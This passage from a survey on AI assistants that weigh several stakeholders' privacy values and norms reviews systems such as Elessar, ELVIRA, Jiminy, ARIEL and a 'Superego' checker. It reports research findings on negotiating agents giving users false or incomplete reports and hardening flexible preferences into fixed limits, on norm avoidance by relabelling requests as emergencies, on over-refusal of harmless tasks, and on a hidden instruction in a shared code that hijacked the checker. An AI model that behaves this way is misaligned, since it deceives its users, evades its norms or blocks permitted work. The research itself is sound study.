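They describe R as the worst individual regret and relate it to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of improving the position of whoever is worst off. But R measures the largest loss on any single value rather than each person's total loss. If only Grace learns the location, Frank loses 5 points across three values. If everyone learns it, Harold loses 4 points on one value. An agent that compared total losses would tell everyone. That isn't clearly better, since Harold had forbidden it, but it shows that "protect the person who loses most" can have two meanings with opposite results.

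### Elessar's simulated society

To test Elessar on more than one family, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students said who they would share their location with in situations such as studying in a library, hiking at night and being stuck in a hurricane, and their answers could depend on who was with them. The researchers then created 580 simulated people with these students' preferences, linked them as family, friends, co-workers or strangers, and moved them between eight places for 2,000 steps. They ran the simulation three times for each decision method.

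Elessar was compared with three alternatives. The first followed only the primary user's preferences, as social networks usually do. The second chose the most restrictive option that anyone present preferred, and the third chose the option preferred by the largest number of people present. The table gives the results for a society with mixed attitudes to privacy. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst experiences that people accumulated over a period, so a higher number means a smaller gap.

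| How the agent decided | Average experience | Best single experience | Worst single experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive option | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Most common option | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar's average was only 2% higher than majority choice's, but its worst outcome was about half as bad. The pattern was similar in societies made up mainly of cautious, careful or relaxed people, though majority choice had a very slightly higher average in the relaxed societies.

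The most restrictive option did worst on every measure except the best single experience. This is a warning for privacy assistants, because withholding information can hurt people too. One respondent wanted everyone to know the location during a hurricane, for security. If Ana's assistant settled every disagreement by choosing secrecy, it would repeatedly favour people like Tom over people who have good reasons to share.

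The researchers set the value of each outcome in advance to reflect the students' answers and calculated "experience" from those values. Nobody experienced or rated the decisions, so these figures do not show whether people would be satisfied. The simulation shows that Elessar protects the worst-off person better than the alternatives if the values are right, but it does not show how an assistant would obtain them.

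### Who may see the photograph

*ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) describes agents designed for disputes like Ana and Tom's. Everyone in a photograph has an agent, and the agents look for an audience that suits the whole group. The candidates are each person's preferred audience and one compromise that was nobody's first choice. The agents can also show a blurred or cropped version to people who aren't allowed to see the original.

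Each agent scores every candidate audience by multiplying its user's utility by a number for her values. Ana's utility rises with each person she wanted to include and falls with each one left out, with more weight given to people close to her. Viewers she did not want count for or against the audience, depending on whether she would rather share too widely or too narrowly.

The number for Ana's values is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values along four broad directions. Mosca and Such translate these into ways of sharing a photograph. Ana ranks the four, and they count for 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in that order. The points are positive if the audience promotes the value and negative if it works against it. The table shows the scores for Tom's preferred audience, the more private one, under two possible rankings.

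| Value, as applied to photographs | Tom's preferred audience | Points if Ana puts others first | Points if Ana puts herself first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making others happy | Promotes it | +4 | +1 |
| Preserving everyone's privacy | Promotes it | +3 | +2 |
| Everyone compromising equally | Works against it | −2 | −3 |
| Getting one's own way | Works against it | −1 | −4 |
| Total | | +4 | −4 |

If Ana's utility from this audience is 10, her agent gives it a score of 40 or −40. The agent of whoever posts the photograph adds up everyone's scores and recommends the audience with the highest total. An accommodating Ana therefore raises the total for Tom's choice. She may well want that, but if Tom is less accommodating, she could give way on every photograph they appear in, because the scores don't depend on earlier concessions.

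The 2021 formula also wrongly gave a positive score to an audience that Ana disliked on both counts, because it multiplied two negative numbers. The formula in *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022) gives such an audience a negative score.

The agents rely on users to cooperate. Tom's agent has to send its scores to Ana's, which reveals something about his values, and it could get the outcome Tom prefers by exaggerating the scores. Mosca planned to drop the assumption of cooperation later to cover revenge porn and bullying. The assumption is reasonable for the more common disputes between friends, but a rival company's agent would have no reason to cooperate.

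### What people thought of the compromise

Mosca and Such tested the agents with people in two studies. In the first, 64 participants imagined themselves in photographs and chose an audience, and software made up conflicting preferences for two other people in each picture. The participants then compared explanations of the recommended compromise across 192 conflicts. They were more satisfied with an explanation than with none, whether it described the benefits of the compromise or compared it with their own choice. There was weak evidence that they preferred the comparison when the agent had rejected their choice.

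The second study recruited 470 people and kept the 335 who passed all the attention checks. It randomly assigned each of them to one of four systems: ELVIRA, one that considered only utility, one that considered only values, and one that copied Facebook by following the wishes of whoever posted the picture. Participants rated how likely they and the other people in the picture would be to accept each recommendation.

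People found ELVIRA's recommendations more acceptable than those based on utility alone or on the poster's wishes, but the differences were fairly small (between 0.18 and 0.30 standard deviations). Overall, ELVIRA did not do significantly better than the system based only on values, though it did among people over 40 and among those who had been in such a conflict over someone else's post.

Only ELVIRA gave reasons for its recommendations, so the explanations may account for some of its advantage. The participants also weren't deciding with real friends, since software generated the others' preferences. The result for values is still encouraging, because people seemed to accept a compromise based on what kind of person they wanted to be as readily as one that also took into account what they would gain.

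In ELVIRA, users set the order of their own values through a questionnaire of 21 short descriptions of people. But Mosca and Such decided what each value means for a photograph and chose to count everyone's score equally. Someone might reasonably think that the score of a person who could lose their job over the picture should count for more.

### A house that smells marijuana

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a system that compares arguments instead of adding up scores, which treats all reasons as amounts. The system, called Jiminy in later work, contains a software representative for each stakeholder, meaning everyone with a say in how the system behaves.

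In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law supply these norms:

| Source | Norm | Value behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | n1: A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly | Health |
| Parents | n2: If a child behaves badly, alert the parents | Responsibility |
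| Parents | n3: If the parents know about bad behaviour, do not alert the police | Autonomy |
| Manufacturer | n4: Do good to customers | Good to customers |
| Manufacturer | n5: Obey the law | Legality |
| Manufacturer | n6: To do good to customers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it | Privacy |
| Law | n7: A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally | Health, legality |
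| Law | n8: If someone behaves illegally, alert the police | Legality |

The teenager has no norms of his own in the example, but he objects that n7 does not apply to medical use. The system builds five arguments:

- **A, from the parents:** The house should alert them and not the police.
- **B, from the law:** The house should alert the police.
- **C, from the manufacturer:** The house should protect its customers' privacy and not alert the police.
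- **D, from the teenager:** If the marijuana is for medical use, nobody can infer that smoking it is illegal.
- **E, from the house's observations:** The smoking is recreational.

A and B attack each other because they reach opposite conclusions, and so do B and C. D attacks B by denying that n7 applies. E attacks D by denying that the use is medical, and no argument attacks E.

The system looks for sets of arguments that can stand together. No argument in such a set may attack another, and whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member must attack it back. A set that meets these conditions and cannot take in any more arguments is called a preferred extension. There are two here:

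- **{B, E}:** B attacks A and C back, and E defeats D. The house calls the police.
- **{A, C, E}:** A and C both attack B back. The house does not call the police.

Both sets are defensible, so the arguments alone do not determine what the house should do. Liao and colleagues therefore use value-based argumentation to also account for the values behind each argument.

### Why "democratic" means calling the police

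Liao and colleagues assume this order of values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, health. The set {B, E} has the values legality and health, and {A, C, E} has responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers and health. To compare the two sets, the system needs a rule that turns an order of single values into an order of sets, and Liao and colleagues consider two such rules.

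Under the democratic rule, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has a value that ranks at least as high. {B, E} is at least as good as {A, C, E} because legality ranks above all five values on the other side. The reverse is not true, since {A, C, E} has no value that ranks as high as legality. {B, E} is therefore better, and the house calls the police.

The elitist rule says that one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some particular value in the other. Both {B, E} and {A, C, E} contain health, which is at the bottom of the order, so every value in each set ranks at least as high as the health in the other. The sets tie, so the rule still doesn't settle whether the house should call the police.

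With a single ranking like this one, the democratic rule compares each side's highest value and the elitist rule compares each side's lowest. The names are misleading, since under the "democratic" rule one top value defeats any number of lesser ones. The house would call the police even if ten more stakeholders objected, as long as none of them appealed to legality. Liao and colleagues say they do not want a system that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image, but with this ranking the democratic rule puts any argument from legality first.

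The elitist result depends just as much on labels. If the parents had written n1 without the label "health", the lowest value in {A, C, E} would be "good to customers". The elitist rule would then require the house not to call the police, even though the smoke, the law and the parents' wishes were unchanged.

### Who ranks the values

Liao and colleagues take the order of values as given. They expect the authorities that approve such systems for sale to supply an order eventually, but suggest that users could set it themselves where a system can't do much harm, as in a home. Whoever sets the order can decide the outcome before anyone has argued. If the parents set it, they would only have to put responsibility first, and the system would never call the police in this case under the democratic rule.

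The teenager has the least influence. D is about the facts and which norm applies, but the system attaches values only to arguments about what to do. Once E has defeated D, the comparison includes nothing he cares about, although he is the one the police would question. E comes from the sensors and background beliefs of the house that is about to report him. He could supply a norm about privacy in his bedroom only if the designers counted him as a stakeholder separate from his parents.

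Liao and colleagues are also concerned that if the norms of the manufacturer and the law have to be submitted first, the user can write his own to defeat them. They suggest studying such problems with social choice theory, which analyses voting rules. Ajmeri and colleagues object that Jiminy looks for a decision the stakeholders agree on, which may not be fair to all of them.

The method does make the dispute easy to inspect. The house can explain that it called the police because the smoking was recreational, the law requires a report, and legality ranks first. A teenager who thinks that the marijuana was medical, or that the law requires no such report, knows what to challenge, whereas Elessar would give him only weights and a score. The second objection could be strong, since a law against possession does not by itself oblige a house to report it.

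A later version of Jiminy relies less on a fixed order of values. It first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments settle the matter. If they don't, it pools the stakeholders' norms, which can then combine into new arguments. If that also fails, it uses rules about which stakeholder has priority in the situation.

In the smart home, pooling would remove the manufacturer's objection, because its norm against reporting customers has an exception for reports the law requires, and the law's norms trigger that exception. The parents' norms would still conflict with the law's, so the house would need a rule for the third step. That rule might put the parents first for minor offences at home and the law first when someone is in danger. Such a rule is easier to discuss than a ranking of abstract values, but someone still has to write it, and it favours one stakeholder as openly as the ranking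 did.

### Pinocchio learns from Jiminy

Jiminy works well if the designers know which facts matter and what each action will lead to. Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that such reasoning often struggles in large, uncertain environments. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It adapts better, but nobody can easily tell what it has learned or which norm it will break when two conflict.

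Alcaraz's thesis combines the two. A learning agent pursues its task while advisers supply the stakeholders' arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. A "judge" weighs those arguments, and the agent learns from the result which actions break a norm. The examples include bans on speeding and on stopping on the road, either of which might have exceptions.

Writing out every exception by hand would take too long, so the thesis also introduces an algorithm that extracts from data the arguments for and against a decision. Alcaraz compares its accuracy on several datasets with that of a support vector machine, a standard classification method. He tests the learning agents in simulated taxi environments and tracks both their rewards and their norm violations. These experiments examine whether agents can learn to follow norms with exceptions, not whether parents, manufacturers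 and police would accept the judge's verdicts.

Alcaraz also identified a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms instead of following them as their designer intended. One way an agent can do this is by creating a situation in which a norm no longer applies. If Ana's assistant learned that her ban on sharing the medication list lapses in an emergency, and was rewarded for completing requests, it might learn to classify more requests as emergencies, and no violation would appear in its log. Alcaraz proposes ways to discourage this and compares them in simulations. The risk is greater when several people supply exceptions, because an agent can look for whichever one suits its task.

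### Negotiating ethics while the system runs

Elessar and Jiminy need weights or norms before they can decide. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that designers cannot settle ethical preferences in advance, because people disagree, circumstances change and some conflicts appear only once a system is in use. They want systems to find out and negotiate these preferences while running.

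Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Frequent flights produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on residents' privacy. Aviation safety rules are hard ethics, so the drone must follow them whatever anyone prefers. Within those limits, operators, residents and conservation agencies could negotiate how often it flies and how much detail it records. The right answer might differ between a nature reserve and a village, or between seasons.

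Designers would then specify how the drone collects preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the law, instead of the trade-off itself. Autili and colleagues also want the drone to record the preferences and constraints behind each decision, so that an auditor can check the decision later.

Most research on automated negotiation concerns prices, where the parties can compare offers on a single scale. Privacy and wildlife have no common unit, and Autili and colleagues don't want to impose one. This avoids the artificial precision of Elessar's weights, but leaves the agents no obvious way to tell when an offer is good enough. The paper sets out research questions but doesn't propose a concrete solution.

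The process of negotiation also raises ethical questions, because someone has to decide who takes part, who represents them and what each side must reveal. Residents who don't know that a drone exists, for example, will not send an agent. Nobody formally sets weights in a negotiation, but the choice of participants partly determines how much each person's values count. Even an agent that takes part may not represent its user accurately.

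### How bargaining changes when the user is there

Tests of negotiating agents usually give each agent a written description of its user's wishes and leave it to bargain alone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the user stays involved, using 11,200 negotiations with eight language models in seven games, such as agreeing on the price of a used car or dividing camping supplies.

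In half of the runs, no user was present. In the other half, one side had a user, played by another language model. Her agent could consult her privately and needed her consent to the final deal, but she could not see what the agents said to each other. The game and the user's wishes were the same in both halves.

The side with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. Its agents made more extreme opening offers overall, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. The gain was largest when the two sides haggled over a single price (35.8%) or divided $100 (25.9%). It disappeared in two games where both players could benefit by trading different items.

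Pan and colleagues also tested users who participated less. One kind answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you". Another discussed her wishes at the start and then gave the same kind of neutral answers.

| User's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Agents that misbehaved towards their user | Agents that misbehaved towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
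| None | – | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Only neutral replies | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| A discussion at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full participation | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Misbehaviour towards the user mostly consisted of giving her a false or incomplete report of the negotiation. One agent, for example, urged its user to accept a price by saying that the seller would go no lower, though the seller had never said so. Agents also misled the other side, by misstating earlier offers or threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase in misbehaviour towards the other side.

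A user who said nothing useful did not increase the payout, but her agent still misbehaved more than an agent with no user. The correlation between misbehaviour and payout was close to zero, so the misbehaviour looks more like a failure to keep track of two conversations than a successful tactic, though Pan and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. Models also differed greatly. With a user fully involved, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards her in 50% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%.

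The most worrying result for disputes about values is that agents sometimes presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed limit. This happened in 17.35% of negotiations with a user present and 2.92% of those without one. One user called her figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". If Tom mildly prefers that his colleagues not see the photograph, but his assistant says he absolutely forbids it, Ana may give up something she cares about more than he does. The same exaggeration would distort Elessar's weights and ELVIRA's scores, which also depend on honest reports.

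The results also suggest that bargaining favours people with time to take part. When two players divide $100, any extra dollar for one comes from the other. If Ana answers her assistant's questions during the negotiation while Tom is at work, she may get a better deal for that reason alone.

The study used two-party games about money and goods, with simulated users who had explicit preferences, and another language model identified the misbehaviour. A dispute over a photograph between real friends could go differently, because Ana and Tom will meet again on Tuesday and each may care what the other thinks. However, the study does identify a practical weakness in the design, since Ana could not see the agents' conversation. If both users received the full record before they consented, Ana could ask Tom whether he had really said "never".

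## Written rules and language models

In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, the agents had their users' wishes only as text, and some treated a flexible preference as a fixed limit. Ana's assistant could also keep her five rules as plain English in its instructions. It would need no formulas, and a language model can apply English rules to requests that Ana never thought of. But the assistant would depend on the model to reason correctly about what it must, may and must not do.

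### Three designs

Designers can divide the work between rules and models in three ways:

| Design | What the language model does | What decides whether an action is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Reads the rules and acts | The same model |
| Separate checker | One model acts, and a second compares each planned action with a written code | The second model |
| Logical layer | Translates rules and requests into a fixed vocabulary | A program that applies fixed rules |

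The agents in Liu's *SovereignPA-Bench* received their rules in the prompt and often broke them. GAAP is closer to a logical layer because a program checks each disclosure against the user's stored permissions.

When the rules are in the prompt, a platform that misleads the model also gets around the rules. A separate checker may catch the mistake, but it may also misread the rules. A logical layer applies its rules the same way every time, but it will apply the wrong rule if the model translates badly into logic.

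### Reasoning about "must" and "may"

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested five models from 2024. Each problem gave a model one or two premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. One set of 640 problems covered 11 patterns of inference between obligations and permissions. Another set of 480 covered eight patterns with two premises. In one example, the premises are "All first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is not required to submit assignments", and the conclusion is "Mia is not a first-year student".

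The researchers tried three prompts. The first contained only the task, the second added one solved example of each pattern, and the third asked the model to reason step by step. The table gives the accuracy on the 640 problems. Since the only possible answers were yes and no, guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Task only | With solved examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 97% | 85% |
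| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 94% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 73% | 73% |

On the problems with two premises, GPT-4o scored 78%, 92% and 86% with the same three prompts.

GPT-4o's mistakes were often inconsistent with its other answers. It always accepted that something not permitted is not obligatory, but it accepted the equivalent step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 34 of 60 problems. The wording explains part of this. GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", because it interpreted "can choose to" as meaning that the matter was optional. Many people would also reject that inference.

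Another mistake, failing to infer "obligatory not to" from "not permitted", is harder to excuse because the two mean the same thing in deontic logic. GPT-4o accepted this inference in 43 of 60 problems, but in only 19 when it reasoned step by step. An assistant with this problem could read that it is not permitted to pass on Ana's medication list and fail to conclude that it must keep the list private.

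Without solved examples, GPT-4o also accepted most inferences like the one from "You must pay your taxes" to "You must pay your taxes or evade them". Such inferences are valid in standard deontic logic (SDL), but most people reject them, a conflict known as Ross's puzzle. The researchers followed most people's judgment and counted GPT-4o's acceptances as errors. GPT-4o made no such errors when given solved examples, but one of those examples was Ross's own case of mailing or burning a letter. The researchers acknowledge that examples may help models match surface patterns rather than reason better.

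GPT-4o also did better when a problem agreed with common sense (94%) than when it contradicted it (72%). This is a particular concern for a personal assistant because its user may have unusual rules. If Ana forbids her assistant to tell anyone her birthday, the assistant has to reason from that rule as reliably as from a ban on sharing her bank password.

Newer models may no longer make these mistakes, but a designer should still test for them before relying on a model to apply someone's rules.

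### When "must" makes a rule

An assistant has to recognise which of Ana's sentences are rules before it can reason from them. Park, Lee and Choi tested whether words such as "must" mislead models at this step (*Deontological Keyword Bias*, 2025). They used 445 sentences that describe duties and 445 everyday sentences that don't, with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B and Exaone 8B.

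Adding one of these words raised the share of everyday sentences that GPT-4o classified as obligations from 2% to 98%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 0% to 54%. People reacted to the words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), their average rating for everyday sentences rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

The models' answers partly depend on how the question is worded. Park and colleagues asked whether each sentence was "deontic", a word that could reasonably describe any sentence containing "should". When they asked instead whether the sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Exaone classified almost no everyday sentences as obligations, with or without the added words. The other models were still misled. The added words also made little difference when models judged whether an obligation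 still applied in 110 scenarios where someone could not fulfil it. The bias therefore seems to affect how models identify obligations more than how they apply them.

GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake. Without the added words, it recognised only 6% of the sentences that described duties. One such sentence describes a father who updates his children's emergency contacts at school. Suppose Ana writes "I should drink more water" and "My medication list stays between me and my doctor". An assistant with GPT-4o's bias might store the remark about water as a rule and overlook the one about her list.

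Examples also helped when Park and colleagues showed the models two sentences that express obligations and two that don't, and asked for reasons. On average, the models then classified 28% of everyday sentences with "must" or a similar word as obligations, down from 88%. They still recognised 95% of the duties.

### ARIEL's use of past decisions

An assistant can avoid translating a user's sentences into rules if it starts from decisions she has already made. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, built a system called ARIEL that works this way. It describes each request by the five features of an information flow in contextual integrity: the type of data, the person they concern, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or conditions. ARIEL then works as follows:

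1. A language model sorts types of data into levels, from least to most sensitive for this user. It relies on her past decisions and fills gaps with what most people would think. It also ranks senders by authority, recipients by trust, and purposes by relevance and safeguards.
2. When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for past decisions about requests that differ from it in at most one feature.
3. The model finds the level of the feature that differs, in both the old request and the new one.
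4. A fixed rule compares the levels. If the user approved the old request and the new one is no more sensitive, ARIEL counts a vote for sharing. If she refused the old request and the new one is at least as sensitive, it counts a vote against.
5. The majority decides. If there are no votes or the votes are tied, ARIEL asks the user.

Suppose Ana let her gym have her pulse readings (level 3) to plan her training, but refused to give it her full medication list (level 5) for the same purpose. The gym now asks for something else:

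| New request | Level | Vote from her approval | Vote from her refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A range for her pulse | 2 | Share | None | Share |
| The name of one medicine | 4 | None | None | Ask Ana |
| Her diagnoses | 6 | None | Refuse | Refuse |

The model must have enough levels to separate one medicine from the full list. If they shared a level, Ana's refusal would cover both, and her trainer would not get the one fact he needs.

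### How this differs from a deontic logic

Flemings and colleagues call the step from an old decision to a new one "logical entailment", but it is weaker than entailment in deontic logic. In one of their examples, a user approves giving a bank her full social security number, so ARIEL infers that the bank may have part of it. The inference is sensible, but the user could approve sharing the full number and refuse to share part of it without contradicting herself. ARIEL's conclusion is a prediction that depends on the model's ranking.

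Two old decisions can also support opposite answers. A logic would report a contradiction or use a priority between the rules, whereas ARIEL counts votes. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could instead ask the user whenever the votes conflict.

ARIEL also has no operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Its two judgements, "appropriate" and "inappropriate", resemble permission and prohibition, but it can't express that the assistant *must* share something. It therefore can't encode the duty to help an ambulance crew (rule 4) or the duty to report a leak (rule 2). If an ambulance crew asked for Ana's list while she was unconscious, and she had made no similar decision before, ARIEL would refer the request to her.

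### ARIEL's error rates

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two surveys in which people had judged whether particular data flows were acceptable. They used responses from 500 people in the survey on smart speakers and 302 in the one on student records. For each person, they treated 60 answers as past decisions and tried to predict another 10.

The evaluation compared ARIEL with four ways of prompting a model directly. Two used only general privacy norms, either the model's own or those from the surveys. The other two gave the model the person's 60 past decisions, and one of them also allowed it to leave the answer undetermined.

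The study reports F1 scores. For approvals, this score combines the share of the system's approvals that were right with the share of the user's approvals that the system found. On student records, GPT-5's F1 score for approvals rose from 74.4% with undetermined answers allowed to 84.8% with ARIEL. This increase, the study's main result, closes 40.6% of the gap to a perfect score. The table converts GPT-5's F1 scores into shares of wrong decisions, leaving out requests that the system referred to the user.

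| How GPT-5 decided | Smart speakers: wrong | Smart speakers: left to user | Student records: wrong | Student records: left to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sense of privacy norms | 33% | – | 40% | – |
| Norms from the survey | 34% | – | 38% | – |
| Past decisions in the prompt | 13.0% | – | 20.6% | – |
| The same, with "undetermined" allowed | 12.3% | 2% | 20.3% | 2% |
| ARIEL | 7.9% | 24% | 12.6% | 47% |

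Past decisions clearly helped more than general norms. ARIEL made fewer mistakes than any of the prompts, but it also left many more requests to the user. To separate the two effects, Flemings and colleagues compared ARIEL with the models given past decisions in their prompts, counting only the requests that ARIEL answered. On those requests, GPT-5 was wrong in 8.5% of cases for smart speakers and 14.0% for student records, close to ARIEL's error rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did nearly as well as ARIEL, though the difference was larger for Gemini on student records.

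Most of ARIEL's advantage therefore comes from asking the user at the right times. GPT-5 would have been wrong on about 27% to 28% of the requests ARIEL left to the user, but it rarely declined to answer when allowed to. A fixed rule detected missing evidence better than the model did. However, ARIEL leaves 47% of requests to the user, who may start clicking whatever makes them go away, as Serramia, Criado and Luck warned.

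ARIEL helped a small model, Gemma 3 4B, more. When the model was prompted with undetermined answers allowed, its F1 score for approvals was 62.5% for smart speakers and 63.4% for student records. With ARIEL, the scores were 75.5% and 80.4%. Flemings and colleagues suggest that a model of this size could run on the user's own device. In that case, an outside provider would not need to see the history of what she has shared and refused.

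The researchers examined 20 mistakes that ARIEL made with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten came from a wrong ranking, often because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the person's past decisions. Five came from putting a feature on the wrong level. In the other five, the person's answers contradicted each other, which no inference rule could have predicted. When the model reasoned in words instead, 14 of 20 mistakes came from treating different things as alike, such as assuming that someone who shares contacts with close friends would share them with housemates.

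ARIEL ranks each feature separately, although the ranking for one feature may depend on another. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather tell a parent her social security number than her income, but would rather tell a friend her income. They assume that requests are honest and leave attacks such as prompt injection to other parts of the assistant.

### A second model as conscience

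*Personalized Constitutionally Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson et al., 2025) proposes a separate "Superego agent" that checks the plans of the "inner agent", which does the work, against written codes. The Superego agent can allow a planned action, block it, suggest an alternative or ask the user.

Users choose one or more "creed constitutions", such as a code for vegans, Jewish dietary law or rules for a school. They set each to a level from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute rule). Below these is a "Universal Ethical Floor" that users can't switch off, much like hard ethics in Exosoul. The researchers built prototypes of a tool for trying such codes and a marketplace for publishing and adapting them. Anthropic's Claude can load the codes through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside data and tools.

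The Superego checks each proposed action in this order:

1. If the action violates the Universal Ethical Floor, block it.
2. If it violates a rule at level 5, block it.
3. If the user's codes are ambiguous or conflict, ask her.
4. If it violates a less strict rule, suggest an alternative that complies.
5. If it violates nothing, allow it.

This looks like a program, but a language model still has to judge whether an action violates a rule, taking its level into account.

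The levels work less well than the priorities in defeasible deontic logic. Suppose Ana puts her ban on sharing the medication list in one code at level 4, and the duty to help an ambulance crew in another at level 5. The crew asks for the list and the inner agent proposes sending it. If the Superego finds that this violates the ban, it either asks Ana, who can't answer, or looks for an alternative. The procedure doesn't let the level 5 duty override the level 4 ban, so the list is sent only if the model decides that an emergency falls outside the ban. If the inner agent never proposes sending the list, the Superego has no action to check and the duty has no effect.

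### What the Superego's tests measured

Watson and colleagues first tested the Superego on HarmBench, a set of tests that includes prompts meant to trick models into giving harmful answers. With it, the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 9.1% to 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.7% to almost zero for GPT-4o.

They also used AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful and harmless tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

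| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 72% | 2.3% |
| With early versions of the Superego | 100% | 52.3% |
| With the revised Superego | 96.6% | 2.3% |

The Superego scored perfectly on harmful requests, but early versions also refused about half of the harmless ones. At an intermediate stage, the researchers reviewed 19 of these refusals and judged 11 appropriate, for instance because a request looked like gift card fraud. They then instructed the Superego to assume, among other things, that users are allowed to use the accounts they have access to. These changes removed almost all the extra refusals, but the researchers made them after studying mistakes on the same test, so the Superego may do worse on requests outside that test.

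In one harmful request that still got through, the user asked the agent to check a doctor's emails for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and to "confirm all paid ones via email". The Superego misclassified this as fraud prevention and missed that confirming them meant sending emails. Watson and colleagues suggest that the Superego may need information about the inner agent's tools.

All these tests used only the Universal Ethical Floor. They provide evidence that a second model can stop harmful actions, but they don't measure whether it follows a user's creed or whether changing the level has the intended effect. Watson and colleagues propose asking users about this in later studies.

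In an informal experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the codes that told the Superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the inner agent write a poem about trees. The Superego complied at first, but began to refuse after users had activated the instruction several times in a short period. When the researchers edited the floor to permit such overrides, it complied again. They interpret the refusals as a kind of intuitive suspicion. For Ana, it would mean that the same code can produce different decisions depending on how often she has used it. The Superego's initial compliance also shows a risk of shared codes, since anyone who writes one for others could hide instructions in it.

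### Mistakes in translation

The main advantages of a logical layer are that it applies rules consistently and that people can check how it reached a decision. For example, they can see in its log that the assistant withheld Ana's list because of rule 1 and because nobody had reported an emergency. A language model can also give reasons, but Flemings and colleagues cite evidence that these often don't match how it reached its answer. In their own tests, asking a model to explain itself before deciding made it worse at predicting from past decisions.

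A language model is more useful when the rules are vague or don't cover a case. None of Ana's rules covers a video of her walking, but a model can infer that the gym could use it to identify her. It can also infer that naming one medicine reveals less than sending the full list, even if nobody has defined "the medication list" for it.

If the model translates and the program decides, mistakes can enter at several points:

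| Step | Possible mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules | The model takes "I should drink more water" for an obligation | The assistant enforces a rule Ana never made |
| Choosing the operator | It turns "may show my free hours" into a duty | Colleagues always see her free hours |
| Placing the condition | It writes rule 2 as O(d → t), with the condition inside the O | SDL derives no duty to report an actual leak |
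| Describing the request | It classifies an ordinary phone call as an emergency | The program releases her medication list |

Park and colleagues' results suggest that the first of these mistakes is common in some models, and ARIEL's wrongly assigned levels are examples of the last. Neither study measures how often models choose the wrong operator or put the condition in the wrong place.

Ana can check her rules for mistakes when she creates them. Her assistant could run the new formulas on a few invented cases and show her the results in plain English, such as "If your trainer asks about one medicine, I will refuse". She could then see that this is not what she meant without having to read any logic. Writing her rules in SIMPL, Le Clainche and colleagues' restricted language, would also prevent some of these mistakes.

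Descriptions of requests are harder to check, because the model writes a new one each time and Ana usually isn't watching. Waldner and colleagues found with their robot that a logical layer doesn't prevent factual errors. If a description is false, the layer can release data even though its reasoning is consistent.

An assistant built on a language model therefore still needs explicit rules for actions it can't undo, such as sending out medical data. Ana's first four rules belong among them, with a priority for emergencies. For everyday requests, writing a formula for each preference would take too much work, and on the requests ARIEL answered, GPT-5 predicted people's choices from past decisions almost as well. A fixed rule about when to ask the user would still help, because GPT-5 rarely identified cases where it had too little evidence.

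Designers can also make the fixed rules depend less on the model's descriptions. Rule 4 could require a digitally signed request from an ambulance service instead of relying on the model's impression that a caller sounds genuine. A program can verify the signature, and a fraudster can't talk the program into accepting a false one. But a real crew without a working signature would then have to treat Ana without her list, unless she has added a rule for that case.

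## Should an assistant follow its user's morality?

Ana's assistant could translate her rules correctly, check every signature and still act wrongly, because the rules themselves might be bad. The argument for following them anyway starts from delegation:

1. Within the law, reasonable people disagree about what is right.
2. When someone delegates a decision, the delegate should make it as that person would.
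3. The company that supplies an assistant has no better claim to decide than its user has.
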